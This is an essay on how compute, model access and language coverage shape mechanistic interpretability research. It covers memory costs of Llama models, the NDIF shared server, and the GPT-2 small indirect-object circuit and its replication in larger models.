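# Who gets to do interpretability research, and how compute and language shape its findings

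## What an interpretability experiment needs

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model as it turns input text into output text. Engineers choose a model's design and training data, but training sets its internal numbers, and nobody writes down what each one is for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists several practical reasons for doing so, including monitoring a model for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting how it will act in untested situations. An experiment needs a copy of the model, a computer large enough to run it, suitable test sentences and often a person who can read them. These resources are spread very unequally across institutions, countries and languages, which raises the question of how far the findings depend on who was able to do the research.

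Most of this research is on language models that use a design called the transformer. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. It writes a sentence by repeating this one token at a time. The vocabulary covers some languages better than others. Llama 3 is a family of models from Meta with open weights, which anyone can download. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, including 28,000 that Meta added to support languages other than English.

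The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward block transforms each token's list separately. Both add their results to the list instead of replacing it, so the list after layer ten is the starting list plus everything the ten layers added. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

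The numbers a model computes as it processes a text are its activations, and they differ for every text. Its parameters, or weights, determine what each layer does and stay fixed after training. The Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers. The one with 405 billion parameters has 126 layers and uses 16,384 numbers per token.

### One experiment from start to finish

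In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) teach the standard procedure with the example of finding which parts of a model supply the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

The researcher starts by loading the model's weights, which are available if the developer has published them or the researcher works for the developer. An outsider studying a closed model can send in text and read the reply but cannot access the computation in between. Loading the weights also requires hardware with enough memory to hold every parameter.

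The experiment also needs pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as "The capital city of France is", which should produce "Paris", and "The capital city of Italy is", which should produce "Rome". Any difference inside the model then comes from the country. A study needs many such pairs, and the model has to complete them correctly or there is no behaviour to explain. Translating the prompts into another language may not be enough, because if the vocabulary splits one country's name into two tokens and the other's into three, the positions in the two prompts no longer line up.

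While the prompts run, software records the activations. A six-word prompt produces little data, but longer texts and larger models produce much more. At two bytes per number, saving one list per layer takes about 0.26 megabytes per token for the 8-billion-parameter model (32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes) and about 4.1 megabytes for the 405-billion-parameter model. A million tokens, a small amount for some methods, would take up about 4.1 terabytes for the larger model.

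The researcher then runs the Italy prompt again, but at one chosen place, such as a single attention head, replaces the activation with the one saved from the France prompt. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that head carries information about the country. The researcher repeats this for every place of interest, which takes up most of the processor time. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 attention heads and the 405-billion-parameter model has 16,128, so testing each head once on one pair of prompts takes that many runs. A faster approximation estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run (a pass that computes how sensitive the output is to each internal number). It can miss effects, so researchers usually confirm its top candidates by swapping the activations themselves.

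The choice of output measure affects which components seem relevant. Rai and colleagues generally recommend the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". A component that promotes capital cities in general raises both scores, so the subtraction cancels its effect. Measuring the score for "Paris" alone would make that component seem relevant to France.

All this locates a component but doesn't explain what it responds to. To find that out, someone has to read the texts that activate it most strongly and identify what they have in common. In one study that Rai and colleagues describe, human labellers were to mark a neuron as interpretable only if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. Labellers therefore need to be able to read the language of the texts. Researchers now often use a large language model as the labeller, but someone still has to check that it reads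 the language well.

### Probes, lenses, patches and dictionaries

The swap in the France experiment is called *activation patching*. It provides causal evidence because the researcher intervenes and observes the effect. The compute it requires rises with the number of places tested.

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of a text, such as whether it is in French, from a model's activations. Training one requires labelled examples of the property. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

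The *logit lens* applies the model's final scoring step to a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It needs no training and very little compute. But it assumes that middle layers encode information the same way as the last one, and the list can mislead when they do not.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these entries features and hope that each will match one recognisable concept. The SAE is trained to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, where x is the original activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and a is the list of feature strengths. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between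 them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual dictionary size as 16 to 128 times the length of the activation, or 65,536 to 524,288 features for one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

A *cross-layer transcoder*, or CLT, imitates the feed-forward blocks of the whole model instead of copying the activations at one point. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defines it so that each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can then graph how the features active on a prompt strengthen or weaken one another as the model predicts the next token. They call a set of components a circuit when such a graph, or a series of patching experiments, shows that the components carry out one task together.

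A dictionary works only for the model it was trained on, so someone must pay to train it before others can use the method cheaply. This training is expensive for large models. Circuit Tracer, a public library for drawing these graphs, first supported two models of about one and two billion parameters and later added one of four billion, according to Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. A researcher studying another model would have to train a new dictionary or choose a different method.

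Zhang and colleagues compare six families of interpretability techniques by the access they require. Every one needs a model's activations, gradients or weights, so none works from the model's replies alone.

### How much memory a model takes

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of a GPU, the type of processor that runs these models, or of several GPUs linked together. The minimum memory needed is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, which is two in a common 16-bit format.

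| Model | Parameters | Weights at two bytes each | Hardware that holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 0.248 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | One 24 GB consumer graphics card |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | Two 80 GB data-centre GPUs |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | Sixteen 80 GB GPUs in two servers, or one newer eight-GPU server |

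GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its 16-bit file on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, is 248 megabytes, which matches the calculated size. An 8-billion-parameter model can still fit on a home graphics card. The RTX 4090, a high-end consumer card, has 24 GB of memory according to indepth.dev's *GPU memory, precision, and multi-GPU inference*. The model takes up 16 GB, leaving 8 GB for the experiment.

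Experiments on a 70-billion-parameter model need data-centre hardware. The standard server versions of NVIDIA's A100 and H100, two widely used GPUs, have at most 80 GB of memory each, too little for the model's 140 GB of weights. NVIDIA's specification gives the later H200 141 GB, so the weights technically fit on one card, but that leaves only 1 GB for the rest of the computation.

The 405-billion-parameter model does not fit in the 640 GB of memory on a server with eight H100s, so Meta ran it on sixteen GPUs across two machines. It does fit on a single newer server, since eight H200s have 1,128 GB and NVIDIA's DGX B300 has 2,300 GB. An institution must still be able to buy or rent the server and supply its power, which is 14.5 kilowatts for the DGX B300.

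These figures cover only the weights. The University of Virginia's *Selecting a GPU for Inference* suggests adding 20% for running the model, but warns that this estimate has tended to be too low on the university's own machines. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rule gives 168 GB, which is more than two 80 GB cards hold. Yet *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (2024), a comparison of models for reading medical records, measured 146 GB for the 70-billion-parameter Llamas and ran them on two A100s. The extra memory depends heavily on how much text the model processes at once, so 20% is a rough starting estimate. Methods that use a backward run need even more memory, because the machine has to keep every layer's activations until that run is over.

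Researchers can also store the parameters less precisely. At one byte per parameter, the 405-billion-parameter model takes up 405 GB, and the team behind vLLM, a program for running large models, recommends an 8-bit version for use on a single server. At half a byte per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB but is less accurate. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) puts the loss in accuracy at roughly 2 to 5%. Someone who only wants answers from the model may not mind the rounding, but interpretability researchers have more reason to, because it changes the activations they study. They need to check any circuit they find in the compressed model against the original.

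### Uneven coverage and biased conclusions

Because of these costs, researchers will study some models and languages far more than others. This uneven coverage does not make their conclusions wrong.

Suppose a model handles twenty languages, and a team testing only English finds an attention head that tracks whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The team claims that the head does this in every language the model handles, and a second team tests the other nineteen. If the head does the same job in all of them, the general claim was right, and the narrow testing had only left it uncertain. If the head does nothing in fifteen of them, the general claim is false, although the claim about English still stands. If the head matters in all twenty languages but only half as much outside English, the claim gets the size of the effect wrong. In the last two cases the conclusion is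 biased, meaning that it is false or wrongly sized because of what the sample left out. The first team's coverage was the same in all three cases, so counting the studies of each language can show that coverage is uneven, but showing bias requires testing the missing languages.

The same reasoning applies to models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats each model, defined by its architecture, starting parameters and training data, as one member of a population. But nobody has settled what a representative sample of that population would look like. Trott compares this with cognitive science, which has long relied too much on studies of English speakers from Western, industrialised countries, putting general claims about human thinking at risk.

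Any finding raises three questions. Who could have done the work, given the weights, hardware and languages it required? What did the researchers find? What happened when someone repeated the work on another model or in another language? The answer to the last question can be mixed, because "the same" circuit could mean components that do the same job, sit at the same depth, appear at the same stage of training or connect to other components in the same way. Trott also proposes a fifth sense, a shared geometric arrangement of the weights or activations.

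In a small experiment, Trott looked for attention heads that focus on the immediately preceding token. The experiment used English models called Pythia in four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine copies of each size trained from different random starting points. The whole analysis ran on a 2022 Mac laptop, so many people could have done it. In all four sizes, the heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens of text, though somewhat earlier in the larger models. Their layer position varied much more than the timing, especially between sizes. Because the models and the test stories were all in English, the experiment doesn't show whether either pattern would hold in another language.

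## Which models researchers study, and a shared server for the large ones

Large models need far more hardware than small ones. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) reviewed 184 papers to see which sizes of model interpretability researchers study. They took the 411 works in the bibliography of a recent survey of the field and removed tutorials, other surveys, papers from before 2019, and papers whose only experiments were on closed, custom or non-transformer models. For each remaining paper, they recorded the largest open-weight model studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 school and professional subjects on which random guessing earns 25%.

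Of the papers since February 2023, when Meta released its first Llama models, 60.6% studied no model that scored 40% or more, although much stronger open models were available by then. The gap in size also grew, with the median open language model released in 2019 and 2020 being 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers, and 10.3 times by 2024.

The team classified each paper by its largest model, so a paper that tests one small model and one strong one does not add to the 60.6%. Many of the older papers study BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, or one of its relatives. Most of these models have no MMLU score, so the team estimated their scores from models of similar size. A low score for those papers therefore indicates little beyond the model's small size.

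The survey's sample is also dated. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reconstruct a model's computation step by step, at three venues in 2025 alone. That count had grown 3.7-fold, so a large part of the literature is newer than the survey.

### Counts since 2024

The newest count covers all of natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, had a language model list every model used in 74,029 papers from 2018 to June 2026. In a hand check of 100 papers, the lists were 94.6% accurate. When a paper used an open-weight model of known size, the model had 7 or 8 billion parameters 44% of the time, and the median size was 8 billion. Models with exactly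 7 billion parameters appear in 12,198 papers, and models with 70 billion appear in 4,605.

So the typical model is still small enough to run on a home graphics card, but it is much better than most of those in the 2024 survey. The count includes every use of a model, though, so a paper that only uses Llama to label data gets the same weight as one that studies Llama's internals.

*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of 1,026 published findings about how particular models behave, is closer to interpretability. It draws on 2024 and 2025 papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The language models that appear most often are from the Llama, GPT and Mistral families. For only a minority of the findings did researchers change something inside a model and observe the effect, and most of those findings rely on open models. The catalogue includes only the papers that an automatic filter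 ranked as most relevant, so its proportions are approximate.

Research on grammar has been slower to move to newer models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers up to July 2025 on transformers' knowledge of syntax. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT, GPT-2 and two BERT variants, RoBERTa and mBERT, together account for 62%. All four models date from 2018 or 2019. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research had looked at one type of image-recognition network, BERT-type models or GPT-type models.

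### Why the models stay small

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the lack of capable open models in earlier years, and suspect that engineering and hardware explain much of the rest. Above about 70 billion parameters, researchers have to make their experiments work on a model split across many GPUs and often several machines. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also lists computing power and expertise as barriers to using open models. Companies will run large open models for customers cheaply, but the usual commercial services return only the model's output, not its activations.

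This explanation holds up well for the largest models. Dong and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how evenly the use of each type of model is spread across institutions. The index is 0 when all institutions have equal shares and approaches 1 when a single institution has everything. In 2026 it was 0.90 for open models above 70 billion parameters, compared with 0.82 to 0.83 for closed models and for open models of up to 10 billion. A hardware barrier would produce that pattern, because it would keep only some institutions from using the largest models.

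Hardware explains less about the papers below the 40% line. In September 2023 the French company Mistral released a 7-billion-parameter model that scores about 60% on MMLU and fits on a 24 GB graphics card, so anyone with such a card could have switched to it. But the survey's bibliography ends in 2024, and many of its papers must have been under way before the model's release. Publication delay may therefore account for a good part of the 60.6%. The later counts fit this reading, since researchers did take up stronger models once there were some that ran on their existing equipment.

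Researchers also lag behind the best available models when they don't need their own hardware. *Frontier Lag* (2026) looks at academic papers that test what AI models can do, most of them in medicine or across several disciplines. The most common models in these papers are OpenAI's closed GPT models, which anyone can use over the internet without owning a GPU, so a shortage of GPU memory can't explain the lag. The gap between the best available model and the average model in the papers grew from 7.64 points on a capability index in April 2023 to 22.46 in April 2026. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was still the second most common main model in 2025. Rapid progress at the top would widen the gap even if researchers kept switching models at the same speed, and some newer models may have been too expensive.

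Researchers may also stay with an old model out of habit, but there are better reasons to do so. Graichen and colleagues attribute the focus on BERT to its early release, strong performance at the time and suitability for many research questions. Using an old model also makes results comparable. If researchers already know from earlier papers what an attention head in GPT-2 does, they can try a new method on that head and see whether it gives the known answer. Some experiments are possible only on models built for research. Trott could not have done his without the extra copies and training snapshots that come with the Pythia models, and developers of large models rarely publish either.

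A small model may also be enough. If it shows the behaviour researchers want to explain, studying it there is cheaper and easier, although the explanation may not carry over to larger models, a question researchers have tested on GPT-2 small. The most serious limitation of small models is that they cannot do some tasks at all, which leaves no behaviour to explain. Research on long chains of reasoning or on deception in complicated situations therefore has to use models that are capable of them.

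### Universities, companies and the cost of starting

Part of the hardware gap is between universities and companies. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models, meaning those that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task. They called a model large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its period. Academic laboratories built about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams built about 81% in 2022.

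The same study compared the hardware used for 2,333 papers at NeurIPS 2021, another leading machine-learning conference. Teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as purely academic teams did, and about 30% of the teams with industry authors had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team. The study also examined about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. When words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became 10% more frequent in a subfield's abstracts, the share of work by academic-only teams fell by 1.73%. In language modelling, it fell by 2.76%. Word counts are a crude measure of compute, and the correlation does not show that cost caused the decline.

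Most of this concerns training, and interpretability researchers usually start with a model someone else has trained. The divide still affects which models exist for them to study. Companies alone produced 16 of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, and universities alone produced one. Academics increasingly work on models that companies choose to release. The number of NeurIPS papers using BERT or its relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend that governments provide computing power for research that companies are likely to neglect, including interpretability research on large models.

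A later study makes the divide look smaller. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, and the amount of computing was not strongly related to whether the senior author worked at a university or a company. Studies that trained models from scratch used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

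The two results are compatible. The mean in Hao's data was 46 GPUs, more than ten times the median, because a few very large projects pull it up. Besiroglu and colleagues compared averages, which are sensitive to such projects. Hao and colleagues also found that companies dominated the very top of the range when they measured processing speed instead of counting GPUs. Their median is uncertain because only 16.5% of papers report the number of GPUs used. For 140 papers, the team compared the published number with the first author's own account, and 46% of those authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported.

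Four GPUs with 80 GB each are enough to hold a 70-billion-parameter model, and plenty of interpretability research, such as Trott's laptop experiment, needs far less. These modest hardware needs are the main reason some researchers recommend the field to newcomers without much money. The work does not require training a frontier model, many of its questions can be studied on small models, and running a model is much cheaper than training one. The software is free. TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, lets users record and change the activations of GPT-style models with a few lines of code.

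I would not stretch the argument to every method.

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of methods that describe a model's components in words, warns that training good sparse autoencoders takes a lot of GPU time. Labelling their features often means paying to use a company's model as well, and the survey calls these costs a barrier, especially for academics. Counts of published papers also miss experiments that people never ran because they assumed they could not afford them. Starting in interpretability is cheap, but some methods and most of the largest models remain expensive to use.

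### How a shared server runs an experiment

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built two tools to make large models cheaper to study. NNsight is a library that researchers install on their own computers. NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a set of servers in the United States that keep open models loaded and run experiments on them for anyone with access.

In an ordinary experiment, the researcher's code runs between the steps of the model's computation, so the person who writes the experiment also has to host the model. NNsight separates the two jobs. For example, the paper's version of the swap from the France and Italy experiment uses the prompts "The Louvre is located in the city of" and "The Colosseum is located in the city of". The researcher writes an instruction to copy one layer's activation from the Colosseum prompt into the Louvre prompt, which changes the model's answer from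 "Paris" to "Rome".

Before carrying out this instruction, NNsight records each operation as a point in a diagram called an intervention graph. Links called getters copy values out of the model's computation, and links called setters write values back in. The combined graph of the model's computation and these operations must not contain a loop, so an experiment cannot feed a late layer's output into an earlier layer during the same run.

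The researcher can run the graph on a local model or add the setting "remote=True" to send it to NDIF as a text file. If the model is split across several GPUs, each receives the whole graph but holds only its own slice of the weights. When the experiment needs a value that is split across GPUs, the server gathers the pieces, applies the change and splits the result again. The server sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

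Many people can use one copy of a model this way, because each experiment changes the computation only for its own run and leaves the weights unchanged. Garçon, which Anthropic built for its own staff, lets researchers run any code on the server. That makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy. In the version of NDIF that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested, users shared a copy by taking turns. Running several people's experiments in the same pass was still only planned.

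The team compared NDIF with running NNsight directly on a high-performance computing server. Using models from OPT, Meta's family of open models, they timed how long each model took to load and how long activation patching took on a batch of 32 prompts.

| Model | Loading, own server | Loading, NDIF | Patching, own server | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 s | 0.15 s | 0.02 s | 0.54 s |
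| OPT 66B | 23.70 s | 0.42 s | 1.89 s | 2.74 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 s | 0.52 s | 0.33 s | 1.00 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 s | 0.70 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s |

NDIF keeps its models in memory, which saves nearly all the loading time, but patching is slower because the request has to travel over the network. This delay uses up the time saved after about eight batches for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and about 114 for the 70-billion-parameter one. A study that patches every attention head would need more batches than either, although NNsight can reduce the delay by bundling many runs into one request. NDIF therefore saves time mainly on short experiments. For a researcher who does not have two 80 GB GPUs, the benefit is being able to study the 70-billion-parameter model at all.

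When the team simulated between 1 and 100 people using the 8-billion-parameter model at once, the median response time rose roughly in line with the number of users. They also compared NDIF with Petals, an earlier system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at just running a model, but NDIF was much faster at patching because it edits activations on the server, while Petals has to send them to the user's computer for editing and then back again.

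### Who can use it

NDIF's *Get Started* offers a free access key and lists Llama 3.1 models of various sizes and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* shows the 405-billion-parameter Llama, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, and says that users can have other models loaded on demand. A practice notebook runs in a web browser, and a web app called Workbench needs no programming, so someone with an ordinary laptop can experiment on the largest Llama.

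The named models are large but no longer new. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and gpt-oss-20B in August 2025. NDIF does more to close the size gap its creators measured than to give researchers recent models, unless users make good use of on-demand loading. It also gives no access to closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could adopt the same design without giving away their weights, but companies would have to choose to do so.

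The US National Science Foundation awarded Northeastern University in Boston $9 million for NDIF, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, supplies the computing. NDIF also works with a network of 63 universities and colleges to build a community of users. It lists 32 papers that have used the service, a modest number compared with the 100 mechanistic interpretability papers at three venues in 2025.

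Public funding also limits who can take part. NDIF's *The Fabric* states that the government-funded computing is for research and educational users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. NNsight and the code for setting up a similar server are available worldwide, but people with no US affiliation or collaborator must supply their own hardware.

Many of the researchers who could gain most from a free server are probably in that position. Dong and colleagues found that richer countries tended to have a larger share of papers using open-weight language models. A share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 20 to 33% higher GDP per person, depending on the year. By 2025, heavier use of older BERT-era models was associated with lower national income. These are correlations, and Hao and colleagues found no consistent link between a country's GDP per person and its number of funded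 papers on large models. Still, among the 20 countries and regions that contributed most to Dong's sample, Brazil had the lowest share of papers using open-weight language models, at 23%. A Brazilian researcher can install NNsight, but without a US collaborator would still have to find the GPUs to run a large model.

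## GPT-2 small, and whether its circuits appear in larger models

Some of the most detailed explanations in interpretability are of GPT-2 small. The model is free and small enough to run on a laptop. It has only 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, so researchers can quickly patch them all on one pair of prompts. It also writes English well enough to have behaviour worth explaining.

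The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how the model completes one type of sentence and published their code. They compared their approach to how biologists study a model organism, a species that also teaches them about others. The circuit has since become a standard test for new methods. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), for example, developed a method on models about a hundred times larger, then tested it on this circuit because Wang and colleagues had already identified which attention head does what. GPT-2 small is also one of four models in a shared benchmark for circuit-finding methods, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

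The circuit is now so well known that language models can describe it from memory. In a test reported in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 listed its main groups of heads, though it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic. An AI agent that appears to find this circuit may therefore only be recalling it.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The example sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure gives the right answer by finding all the names, discarding any that appears twice and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 points.

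The team needed a more selective form of activation patching to find the heads responsible. Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a head, so it can't show whether the head affects the answer directly or through other heads. *Path patching* replaces a head's output only along its direct route to a chosen target. The replacement comes from running the model on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and the task has no answer. The team started with the heads that directly affect the final scores, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on back towards the input. They found 26 heads in seven groups.

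| Group | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and also signal that "John" is a repeat |
| S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
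| Negative name movers | Final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Final "to" | Do the copying if the name movers are missing |

The three name movers had the largest positive effect on the answer. On average, they put 59% of their attention on "Mary". When these heads attended to a name, their output ranked that name among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

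The team also used path patching to find the four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John). When the team replaced the signal from these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The signal contains the name to avoid and its position, and the position matters more. To find out where the position comes from, the team patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that had a different position signal. This reduced the score difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

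When the team removed all three name movers, the score difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. The team suspects that the backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not depend on any one of them.

### How much the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues next switched off every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average output over the three-name sentences. The remaining 26 heads preserved 87% of the score difference.

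The 87% figure doesn't measure how complete the circuit is. If the circuit contained everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should affect both equally. This was roughly true when the team removed random sets of heads or one whole group. But when it searched for the worst case, the team found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 points apart, most of the model's original score of 3.56. The model must have ways to reach the answer that the circuit leaves out. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the model's overall score about as well, so a high percentage on this test is weak evidence of a full explanation.

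The circuit also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, although removing all but the first makes the model fail the task. Still, the circuit helped the team find a weakness in the model. Since the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated the other name too. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%.

The circuit also depends on how the sentence is written. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) created seven variants of the task, some with three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, then tested it on related variants. Each circuit worked on the other's sentences in only 3 of 21 pairs, none of them in GPT-2 small. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*,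 Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 small's circuit changes with the order of the names, while the circuit in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model is more sensitive to small changes in wording. Two studies that use different sentences may therefore find different circuits even in the same model.

### The same steps in larger models

Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and suspected that its behaviour was more complex. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did the full analysis in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* and found every component of the original circuit in the larger model. The main difference was a negative head that attended only to the second "John" and lowered the score of the wrong name, whereas negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name.

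Merullo and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 medium reuses these heads for a different task, which was to give the colour of one object from a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter". The two tasks shared 25 (78%) of the 32 most important heads, but the inhibition heads sent a noisy signal that did not help with the colours. When the team adjusted four middle-layer heads to act as they do in the name task, accuracy on colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is good evidence that the heads do a general job, but it covers only one model.

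Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the circuit across model sizes in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used the Pythia models, whose developers published 154 snapshots of each model from its training on 300 billion tokens. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, never learned the name task. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, whatever the model's size.

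Individual heads sometimes changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task because other heads took over that function. The team measured how much of the effect at each step passed through the expected kinds of head. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer, with no sudden changes during training. The circuits differed slightly between model sizes (the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads, for example), and larger models tended to have larger circuits.

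All the Pythia models share a basic design and training data, so the study can't show whether the same steps appear in other families. The team also left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search because of the compute required.

### Different heads, even at the same size

A larger model's circuit may use different heads for reasons other than size. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in random seed. One run carried the answer to a task in a single head and another needed five, although their accuracy was similar (99% and 97%). *Beyond Patching* (2026) compares GPT-2 small with a Pythia model of similar size. Related tasks mostly had similar circuits in both models, but the heads that served many tasks differed in position and importance between the two.

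Models can also differ in which kind of head matters most. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models that each use about a billion parameters per token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them. Xu removed one kind of head at a time and measured accuracy on the name task. Pythia lost the most accuracy without its previous-token heads (82 percentage points), OLMo without its S-inhibition heads (32 points) and OLMoE without its name movers (18 points). Removing random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by about 7 points in OLMo and less than 1 in OLMoE.

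However, a group of heads can be important even if removing it doesn't lower accuracy. Pythia's accuracy rose by 7 points without its name movers, so Xu concluded that they do not cause the answer. But GPT-2 small also does nearly as well without its name movers, because backup heads replace them. Removing Pythia's name movers and S-inhibition heads together lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition heads alone, so Pythia may have backup heads too. Xu's results show that the models depend on each group to different degrees, but they are weaker evidence that the models follow different steps.

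Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57% of the time and concludes that the model can't do the task. This is hard to reconcile with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues report, or with the 79.7% accuracy in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The prompts differed between studies, so I would not conclude much from the 57%.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that a model's design matters more than its size. Disrupting 80% of the name task required removing two to five heads in Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but only one head in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion. Venkatesh attributes the difference to Qwen2.5's design, in which groups of heads share part of their computation, so a single failure affects several of them. But the two families also have different training data, and Venkatesh acknowledges that the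 study can't separate the two causes. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in the first layer, and removing a single first-layer head also ruins their recall of facts, so removing such a head may simply damage the model's basic processing of the text.

### A skill that the smaller model lacked

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind studied how the company's closed model Chinchilla connects the answer to a multiple-choice question to its letter. Only the largest of three versions could do this. On the MMLU exam, the 70-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. The smaller version's score rose to 32% when the team scored the text of each answer instead of its letter, so it had some of the knowledge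 but couldn't pick the matching letter.

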